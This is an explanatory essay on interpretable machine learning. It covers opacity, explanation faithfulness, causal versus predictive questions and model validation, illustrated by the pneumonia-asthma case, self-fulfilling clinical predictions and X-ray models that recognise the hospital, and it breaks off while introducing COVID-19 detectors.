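# The limits of explaining machine-learning models: opacity, correlation and validation

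## What a learned model is and what explaining it would mean

A learned model is a function whose numerical parameters are fitted to data instead of set by a programmer. It takes an input, such as a scan or a loan application, and returns an output, such as the probability of a tumour or of a default. Hospitals, lenders and courts use such models, and many of them predict well even though nobody can fully explain how they reach a given output. The field that works on this problem is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) date its rise as a formal field to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They complain that its researchers still do not agree on what its basic terms mean.

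### How fitting sets the parameters

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for parameters that earlier measurements have determined. On this definition, Newton's law of gravity, with its one measured constant, is a model in the same sense as a neural network, though the two differ in size.

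A small case shows what fitting does. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, use records from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20, to predict a pupil's maths grade from the same pupil's grade in Portuguese. They assume a straight line:

predicted maths grade = a + b × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Here 12.55 is the average Portuguese grade. Fitting means choosing a and b to bring the predictions as close as possible to the recorded maths grades, usually by minimising the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual grades. The best values are a = 10.46 and b = 0.77. Anyone can see how this model makes a prediction. For a pupil with an average Portuguese grade it predicts 10.46, and for a pupil three points above that average it predicts 10.46 + 3 × 0.77 = 12.77.

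Freiesleben and colleagues then fit a neural network to all the recorded input variables, including age and parents' education. Each of its three layers multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants, and passes each sum through a simple function that turns negative values into zero. A neuron is the part of a layer that computes one of these sums and outputs a single number. To fit the network, a computer starts with arbitrary weights, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. On pupils left out of the fitting, the mean squared error falls from 16.0 for the straight line to 8.9 for the network, so the typical error falls from four grade points to roughly three.

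What the network lacks is anything like the readable 0.77. Suppose a large positive weight connects the Portuguese grade to some neuron in the first layer. A better grade pushes that neuron's sum up. If the sum is still negative, the neuron puts out zero as before and the weight makes no difference to this pupil. If the sum is positive, the next layer may multiply it by a negative number, and the better grade then lowers the prediction. The effect of one weight depends on all the others. A person who holds the complete file of weights can recompute every prediction exactly and still have no idea what the network has picked up about pupils. (Whether researchers can read individual neurons in a language model was still in dispute in 2026.)

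### Opaque and transparent models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a model can be a "black box" because a company keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for anyone to follow. The standard example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. Rudin reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does. So COMPAS may not be hard to understand, and publishing its formula could be enough to make it clear. Publishing a deep neural network would help much less, because the obstacle is its complexity. Opacity also depends on who is looking. Afroogh and colleagues note that a model its developers can follow may still be opaque to a doctor.

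In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) separates three meanings of transparency, the opposite of opacity. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take in the whole model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. The straight line for school grades easily meets this standard, but a linear model with 5,000 inputs does not, although it has the same form. If each input took five seconds to multiply by its weight and add to the total, a single prediction would take almost seven hours, and nobody could hold all 5,000 terms in mind.

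That large model might still have decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning of its own. Lipton urges caution here too. In a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient on vaccination looks meaningful, but it can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A plausible reason is that frail people get vaccinated more often and also catch flu more easily. Frailty would then be a confounder, a factor that influences two others and so makes them vary together without either causing the other.

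Algorithmic transparency, the remaining sense, concerns the training procedure. Fitting a linear model provably arrives at a unique solution. Deep networks have no such guarantee, though training them works well in practice. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep ones, and that a large enough linear model can be less transparent than a compact network.

### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

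An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how each input changes the output. Rudin describes such models as constrained. They may, for example, use only a handful of variables, or allow the output only to rise as a certain input rises. Rudin wants them used for all high-stakes decisions, and argues that they usually lose little accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms compared differed by at most 1%.

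A post-hoc explanation leaves the opaque model in place. After training, a separate method produces an account of the model's output, such as a sentence, a highlighted patch of an image, or a set of attribution scores. These scores quantify how much each input variable contributed to one prediction under a stated rule.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. They imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to justify its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the system reached its answers.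 Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Human ratings don't help either, because a person who could judge whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model. A better check is to erase the inputs that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can never be perfectly faithful, because an explanation that matched the model completely would replace it. An explanation can also match most of a model's predictions and still be unfaithful. Criminal history and age correlate with race in US data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most predictions of a model that doesn't use race. Rudin's argument seems right for explanations of the whole model, but a partial statement, such as "this input was never used", could still be exactly true. Jacovi and Goldberg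 also expect strict faithfulness to remain unattainable, but propose grading it, so that researchers can say for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

### The model, its predictions and the world

The 0.77 means that if someone enters a Portuguese grade one point higher, the predicted maths grade goes up by 0.77. This is a claim about how the model computes, and arithmetic proves it. For an opaque model, researchers test such claims by experiment. They change an input or switch off an internal part, which is called an ablation, and record what happens to the output. They also use these experiments to look for circuits, sets of parts that carry out one piece of the computation. The experiments produce causal findings, but only about the model.

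How well the model predicts is a different question. We can answer it without looking inside the model, by calculating its error on pupils left out of the fitting.

Another question is how the world works, for example whether extra Portuguese lessons would raise a pupil's maths grade. The model cannot settle this, since pupils with more support at home might do better in both subjects. An answer needs either an experiment that assigns lessons at random or observational data together with causal assumptions that somebody is prepared to defend. Freiesleben and colleagues think a well-tested model can teach scientists something about the world, and they give a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91 for the slope of their line. But they say that without further assumptions, such an analysis reveals only association.

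These questions are easy to confuse. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) documents how applied researchers turn correct statements about a model's predicted outcome into claims about the outcome itself. The confusion is older than deep learning. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, found statisticians across many disciplines conflating causal explanation with prediction. People can also answer one question while leaving another open. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Clinical trials support its effectiveness, but its mechanism is still not fully understood.

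### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association questions are about what goes with what, such as whether people who took aspirin for a headache recover more often than people who did not. Intervention questions are about what happens if we change something, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether my headache, which went away after I took aspirin, would have gone away without it.

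Some invented figures for 200 people show how far apart the answers can be. Each cell gives the number who recovered within an hour.

| Headache | Took aspirin | Took nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Overall, the people who took aspirin recovered less often. A model predicting recovery from aspirin use alone would be right to treat aspirin as a bad sign. Yet aspirin helped in both groups. Severity is the confounder, since people with severe headaches reach for the bottle more often and also recover less. Pearl writes the association as P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among those seen to have x, and the intervention as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if we set x ourselves. When severity, z, is the only confounder, the second follows from the data by the formula

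P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The recovery rate if everyone gets the same treatment is the average of that treatment's recovery rates at each level of severity, weighted by how common each level is. If mild and severe headaches are equally common, 70% of people recover when everyone takes aspirin and 55% when nobody does.

The formula assumes that nothing else confounds the comparison. These figures cannot confirm that assumption, because they would look the same if some unrecorded factor were also at work. The effect is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the evidence is consistent with more than one answer. More data of the same kind would not help. A randomised trial would, but even a trial does not settle the counterfactual, because nobody can observe the same person on the same afternoon both with and without the pill.

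The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes Pearl's upper boundary, between interventions and counterfactuals, arguing that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) gives formal grounds for drawing the line elsewhere. Pearl replies that the two levels differ in a strict technical sense. The dispute does not affect the lower boundary, between seeing and doing, and ordinary predictive models fall below that boundary.

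### Measuring how well a model predicts

A flexible model can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still fail on new cases. Modellers therefore use a held-out test, in which they set some of the data aside before fitting and compute the error on that part alone. This test is limited because the held-out cases come from the same source as the rest. Lipton imagines a collection of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels every orange object as a basketball will do well on held-out photographs from that collection. Colour here is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. External validation is a more demanding test because it uses data from places, times or people not included in the data used to build the model.

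For models that estimate a risk, two measures matter most here. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely estimated risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the people given a risk of 20% turn out to have the disease.

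Suppose a model gives two sick patients risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three healthy ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and the model ranks all but one correctly (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The risks add up to 2.1 expected cases, close to the actual two, though five patients are far too few to judge calibration. Dividing every risk by 100 leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the risks then add up to only 0.021 expected cases, and the sick patient who was given a risk of 0.8 gets 0.008, which would be falsely reassuring.

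Real models show milder versions of this gap. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. In an external validation on 894 women recruited from 2015 to 2019, the model ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.91, but underestimated their risk overall. Its predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers, while 434 of the women had cancer.

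Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a prediction model can harm patients even when its discrimination (its ability to rank them) or its calibration looks strong after deployment. For example, a model might give certain patients poor prospects, leading their doctors to withhold a demanding treatment that would have worked. The patients then do badly, as predicted, and the model looks accurate. Deciding whether to treat requires comparing what would happen with and without treatment, but the record contains only what happened under the treatment the doctors chose.

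## A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University looked for a way to cut the cost of treating pneumonia. Many patients could recover at home, where care is cheaper and most people are more comfortable. The researchers wanted a model that would estimate a new patient's risk of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. They decided not to use one of their most accurate models, a neural network, because of a pattern involving asthma. People have cited that pattern ever since in arguments about interpretable models.

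### Eight models with nearly the same error

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) is based on the records of 14,199 adults who left 78 hospitals in 23 US states, alive or dead, in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. The team used 46 variables for each patient, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. They fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

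The team matched the test to its purpose by counting the deaths among the patients each model ranked as safest. Fewer than 1.5% of patients had died in roughly the safest 30%, as ranked by any of the models. For groups ranging from the safest 10% to the safest 60%, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

The models differed greatly in size. One used nine variables and ten parameters, few enough to work through on paper, while the neural network used all 46 variables and about 600 weights. The team's reference model was logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a study would need at least 27,000 patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any of the other models, and more than two million for some comparisons.

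All these patients had been in hospital, so the records contained nothing about pneumonia treated at home. Cooper and colleagues state openly that they therefore had to assume a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They add that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be the ideal check, but it would be unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

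### The asthma rule

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. An example rule in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen reading above 47.5. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low risk. Of the 4,352 test patients, one set of rules that met this target labelled 1,521 as low risk, of whom 15 had died. Those 15 died despite hospital care, and nobody could say how many of the 1,521 would have died at home.

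According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the rule learner also found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana had worked on the original project. This later account is the main source for the episode because neither 1990s paper includes the rule.

The model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia matched the patient records. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

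Because the rule learner had learned this pattern, the team reasoned that the neural network must have learned it too. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as dropping the asthma variable or refitting without the asthma patients, but they worried about the patterns they hadn't found. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that they could set to zero or make positive. They accepted lower accuracy in return. The neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher on these data, and on another pneumonia dataset it was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

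Researchers could easily have tested the network for the asthma pattern, without understanding its weights, by changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" for a few hundred patients and recording how the predicted risk changed. But a test like that requires someone to suspect a particular pattern first. The 46 variables form 1,035 pairs and over 15,000 triples, any of which could have hidden a similar problem.

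### Low risk under which care?

A correct prediction can be dangerous to act on, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom have asthma. It sends those 100 to intensive care and gives the rest ordinary care.

| Patients | Care they received | Deaths in the records | Deaths if everyone got ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | Intensive | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
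| 900 without asthma | Ordinary | 99 (11%) | 99 (11%) |

A model fitted to these records will estimate that

P(death | asthma) = 0.05 and P(death | no asthma) = 0.11.

Both estimates are right, and they will stay right for new patients as long as the hospital goes on treating people in the same way. External validation would not reveal a problem either, if the second hospital also sent its asthma patients to intensive care. But a doctor who is deciding whether a patient can do without intensive care needs a different quantity:

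P(death | do(ordinary care), asthma) = 0.20.

If the hospital sends home everyone whose estimated risk is below 8%, it sends home all the patients with asthma and no one else. Even if home were as safe as an ordinary ward, 20 of them would die instead of 5.

Asthma can look protective even if some asthma patients don't get intensive care. Suppose 70% get it, and doctors choose them regardless of how ill they are. Then the recorded death rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%, which is still below 11%. With these death rates, asthma looks protective whenever more than 60% of asthma patients get intensive care.

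Asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents deaths. Having asthma therefore does improve a pneumonia patient's chances in this hospital, but only through the treatment that the hospital is considering withdrawing. This problem is loosely called confounding by treatment, although the care is not strictly a confounder of asthma and death, because it does not influence whether someone has asthma.

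The records in the table also cannot supply the figure of 20%, because they include no asthma patient who got ordinary care. Any value would fit the records equally well, so the effect is not identifiable. If a few asthma patients had received ordinary care, the records would provide some evidence, but doctors would probably have picked the mildest cases, so their raw death rate would be too low an estimate.

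### How an additive model exposed the rule

Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model. A model of this kind gives each input variable its own curve and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the estimated probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that converts one variable's value into risk points. In logistic regression, every f is a straight line. In the additive model, the fitting program builds each curve from many small decision trees, so the curve can follow nonlinear patterns in the data. A fuller version adds terms for pairs of variables, which a reader can inspect as heat maps. The pneumonia model included ten of these pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

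A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to about −2.2 points. The age curve subtracts 0.27 points for patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 for patients aged 86. If every other term is zero, the totals are −2.47 and −1.85, which convert to risks of about 8% and 14%.

The readable additive model was no less accurate than the opaque methods on these data. It had an AUC of 0.854 on held-out patients, or 0.858 with pairs of features included. Logistic regression reached 0.843, and two opaque methods that combine many decision trees reached 0.846 and 0.849. The paper's results table leaves out the old neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the same work, reports that the additive model was as accurate as the best of the project's networks.

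The asthma graph has two values, and the one for "yes" is lower. Anyone looking through the graphs can spot this and fix it by deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma adds risk. The graphs also revealed patterns that the original team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and the heart-rate curve had an odd shape. When Caruana and colleagues looked into the curve, they found no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120, because the database had stored both normal and missing values as zero.

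### What the graphs could not supply

None of the model's 46 variables records whether a patient went to intensive care, so inspecting the model could not explain the asthma pattern. The explanation had to come from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Caruana and colleagues only suspect the same explanation for chronic lung disease and chest pain, and they call for further investigation. They are equally unsure about two jumps in the age curve, at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second might be an accident of fitting. They warn readers not to interpret the curves causally, since adding or removing a variable and refitting could change the curves for the other variables.

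Repairing the model also requires outside knowledge. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for editing additive models and uses it to delete the asthma effect, so that asthma patients are given an average risk. The paper calls this edit conservative because their true risk may well be above average. In the invented hospital, the edited model would give them a risk of about 10%, when their risk under ordinary care is 20%. It would be better to raise the asthma effect above zero, but someone would have to choose by how much, and the records contain no figure to base that on.

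*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, adding a missing variable closely correlated with asthma and refitting the model. A record of intensive care would be an obvious candidate. This could work if enough asthma patients had gone without intensive care and the other variables captured how ill the patients were.

Deleting the asthma term makes predictions worse on held-out patients, because those with asthma got intensive care and most of them survived. Someone who chose between the two versions by AUC or calibration would probably pick the dangerous one, which keeps the asthma term.

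### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin wants interpretable models for all high-stakes decisions and calls it a myth that they must be less accurate. She criticises a well-known DARPA graph of accuracy falling as interpretability rises, because it shows no data and has no units on its axes. In 2018 a credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and one of them, an additive model, won a prize.

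Rudin also argues that readable models can end up more accurate, because people who understand a model find mistakes in the data and correct them before refitting the model. The heart-rate curve is this sort of discovery. Another argument is that readable models let people see what information is missing. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see this may not realise that the score needs adjusting. A doctor who doesn't know that a pneumonia score ignores intensive care may make the same mistake.

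But why should a simple model ever match a complex one? Rudin's answer starts from what is called the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

Rashomon set = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

Here ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. A finite dataset can't distinguish sharply between models, so this set is often large, and its members can make quite different predictions for the same person. Rudin argues that a large and varied enough set probably includes some functions that a simpler function can closely imitate, and that the simpler function then also belongs to the set. Very different algorithms often score about the same, which Rudin takes as a sign that large sets are common.

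The pneumonia project fits well with Rudin's argument that a large set of good models is likely to contain a simple one. Eight methods came within one percentage point of each other, and one of them needed only ten parameters. But Rudin presents the argument as a theory that may or may not hold, and such a set could in principle contain no simple model.

Finding the simple model can also be hard. One approach is to search for the set of rules that minimises

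share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Such problems are computationally hard in general, but the CORELS algorithm solved one for re-arrest data from Florida in under a minute. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expert time, but considers this small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in medicine or the courts.

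Rudin derives two possible legal requirements from this. The stricter one would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin concedes that the ban could discourage companies from doing useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues restate the ban so that the organisation has to prove that no similarly accurate interpretable model exists. They expect that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for these high-stakes decisions.

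I think the pneumonia case supports Rudin on accuracy and on detection, but it also shows how limited the protection is.

Any model that predicts well from those records will tend to give asthma patients a low risk, and both the rules and logistic regression did. People can notice the pattern in a readable model if they look and know enough medicine to be suspicious.

### Where simple models lose accuracy

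*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a follow-up study by members of the pneumonia project, takes a different position from Rudin's and argues for seeking the highest possible predictive performance. This argument has some force because pneumonia affected over three million Americans a year in the 1990s. A model that made one fewer mistake per thousand patients could have changed the outcome for many people.

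Recent comparisons suggest that whether a simpler model is less accurate depends on the kind of data and the kind of simplicity. Additive models do well on tabular data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. The explainable boosting machine, a descendant of Caruana's additive model, had the highest average AUC, at 0.919, and two opaque tree-based methods each scored 0.917. The paper's own, more compact models scored 0.006 to 0.014 lower. The additive form therefore did not reduce AUC on average, but making the model smaller did.

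In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, did best at predicting quantities. Methods designed to produce very small models took much longer to train, which supports Rudin's warning about the computing required.

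Straight-line models are less dependable. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.70 and the best opaque model 0.72. On another, they scored 0.36 and 0.97. A single decision tree scored 0.93 on that second dataset, so most of the loss came from using a straight-line model and very little from requiring a readable one. On a third dataset, though, the tree scored only 0.45, against 0.64 for the best opaque model.

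An additive model can represent the effects of single variables and selected pairs, but it misses effects that depend on many variables at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that these models lose accuracy when such interactions dominate, and that deep networks generally do best where data are plentiful. Such interactions dominate in images, where a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. Rudin describes an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from its training images and is about as accurate as the network it was built from. Knowing which parts it compares gives a looser understanding than reading an additive model's curves. Image models also have their own version of the asthma problem, such as X-ray models that recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

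A simple model can even create a false pattern. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) studies childhood asthma attacks in coastal Virginia. In the simplest model, sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, appeared to protect children. In a somewhat richer model that included interactions with temperature and other pollutants, the estimated relative risk for sulphur dioxide was 10% higher, and the protective effect disappeared. Neural networks predicted better than the richer model but were harder to explain.

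### Accurate predictions that cause harm

A readable model can still do harm when people act on its predictions, and its accuracy may even improve in the process. Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical medical centre that gives all its end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy to relieve symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers fit a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts poor survival for them and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients it would have helped and still giving it to patients who gain nothing from it.

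These numbers are invented, and each group has 100 patients. Radiotherapy makes no difference for patients with slow-growing tumours, but raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing ones.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

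The new policy causes 20 additional deaths within six months. It also widens the gap between the groups, so the model ranks patients better than before. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would miss the harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They prove that if a centre used to treat everyone, and the treatment never reduces survival, then withholding it from patients with poor predictions cannot lower the AUC. This holds however accurate the model was initially. In simulations with realistic treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

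The opposite also happens. Suppose doctors start giving a preventive drug to people whom a model rates as high risk for a heart attack, and the drug works. Fewer of these people have heart attacks, so their rate moves closer to that of the low-risk group, and the model's AUC falls. A hospital might then withdraw the model even though it was helping to prevent heart attacks.

Calibration, by contrast, gets worse in the radiotherapy example. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive, so a calibration check would flag a problem. It would also flag one after a beneficial change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if treatment decisions stayed the same or the changes did not affect outcomes.

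These proofs assume one yes-or-no variable and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. The asthma case falls outside them because hospitals were already treating asthma patients differently. Its statistics would also have looked different, since sending the asthma patients home in the invented hospital lowers the AUC from 0.53 to 0.46. Monitoring would therefore have revealed the problem, but only after the extra deaths.

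Self-fulfilling predictions can be harder to detect when a hospital keeps using the outcomes to judge or update its model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of ECMO, a demanding treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, and the model puts certain stem-cell transplant patients below that threshold. Without ECMO, more of them die. If the technology later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer offers them the treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, but this leaves less data to learn from.

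Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each available treatment, which requires causal assumptions or experiments. To find out whether a model helps patients, they favour a trial that gives some randomly chosen doctors access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Researchers can run such a trial without knowing how the model works and without choosing at random which patients to send home. Cooper and colleagues proposed the same design for their pneumonia models in 1997.

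## X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

The pneumonia models of the 1990s used 46 named variables, so doctors could at least ask why asthma lowered the predicted risk. A chest X-ray model typically uses about 50,000 pixels, too many to examine one by one. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such a model stays accurate at hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

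The researchers gathered 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained convolutional neural networks, each with almost seven million parameters. These networks, the usual kind for images, detect local patterns by sliding small grids of weights across a picture. The table gives the AUC on X-rays left out of training.

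| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the last row, the network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.733 on NIH patients and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients, but 0.931 on the same patients mixed together. The mixture is easier because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. Across the two collections, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, about 73% of the time the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A model that can tell the hospitals apart can rank all those pairs correctly without using the lungs. Zech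 and colleagues also tried a rule that ranked patients by hospital alone, and its AUC was 0.861.

In Indiana the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815, well below its internal test score of 0.931 but higher than either single-hospital network. Pooling the data therefore did no visible harm there, but it made the internal test score much too high as a guide to performance elsewhere. The Indiana score is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

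Another network, trained to name the source of an X-ray, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. This shows that the images reveal the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used that information. Zech and colleagues found better evidence that it did by building several training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, always with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Moving the sick patients to one hospital was enough to raise the network's internal score and lower its score on images from Indiana. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana.

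### Why training rewards a shortcut

Fitting a classifier means minimising its average loss on the training data:

average loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the prediction for image i, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. The penalty doesn't depend on which part of the image the prediction came from, so a correct prediction gets the same penalty whether it is based on a metal marker in the corner or on the lungs.

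As an invented example, suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays. In hospital A 90% of patients are sick, and in hospital B 10% are. A shadow on the lungs appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. Each hospital prints its own style of marker on the film.

| Marker | Shadow on lungs | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 720 | 20 |
| A | No | 180 | 80 |
| B | Yes | 80 | 180 |
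| B | No | 20 | 720 |

A model that uses only the shadow is right for 1,600 of the 2,000 patients (80%), while one that uses only the marker is right for 1,800 (90%). Using both doesn't improve accuracy further. Among patients with marker A and no shadow, 180 are sick and 80 healthy, so "sick" is still the better answer. The most accurate yes-or-no rule for these data therefore ignores the lungs. A network that outputs probabilities would make some use of the shadow, but it would still give a patient without a shadow a 69% risk at hospital A, and a patient with one a 31% risk at hospital B.

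Training favours weights that respond to the marker because they lower the loss on more images than weights that respond to the shadow. A printed letter is also probably easier to detect because it looks much the same every time. On held-out images from the same two hospitals, the marker rule is still right 90% of the time. At a third hospital that uses marker A and where 10% of patients are sick, the marker rule calls everyone sick and is right 10% of the time, while the shadow rule is still right 80%.

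### COVID-19 detectors and knee X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained detectors on data even more lopsided than this example. All their positive X-rays came from one source and all their negative ones from another, so a detector could use any consistent difference between the sources to tell them apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind. They took positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and negative images from the NIH's collection of 112,120. They also assembled a second dataset that seemed less prone to this problem because all its X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain.

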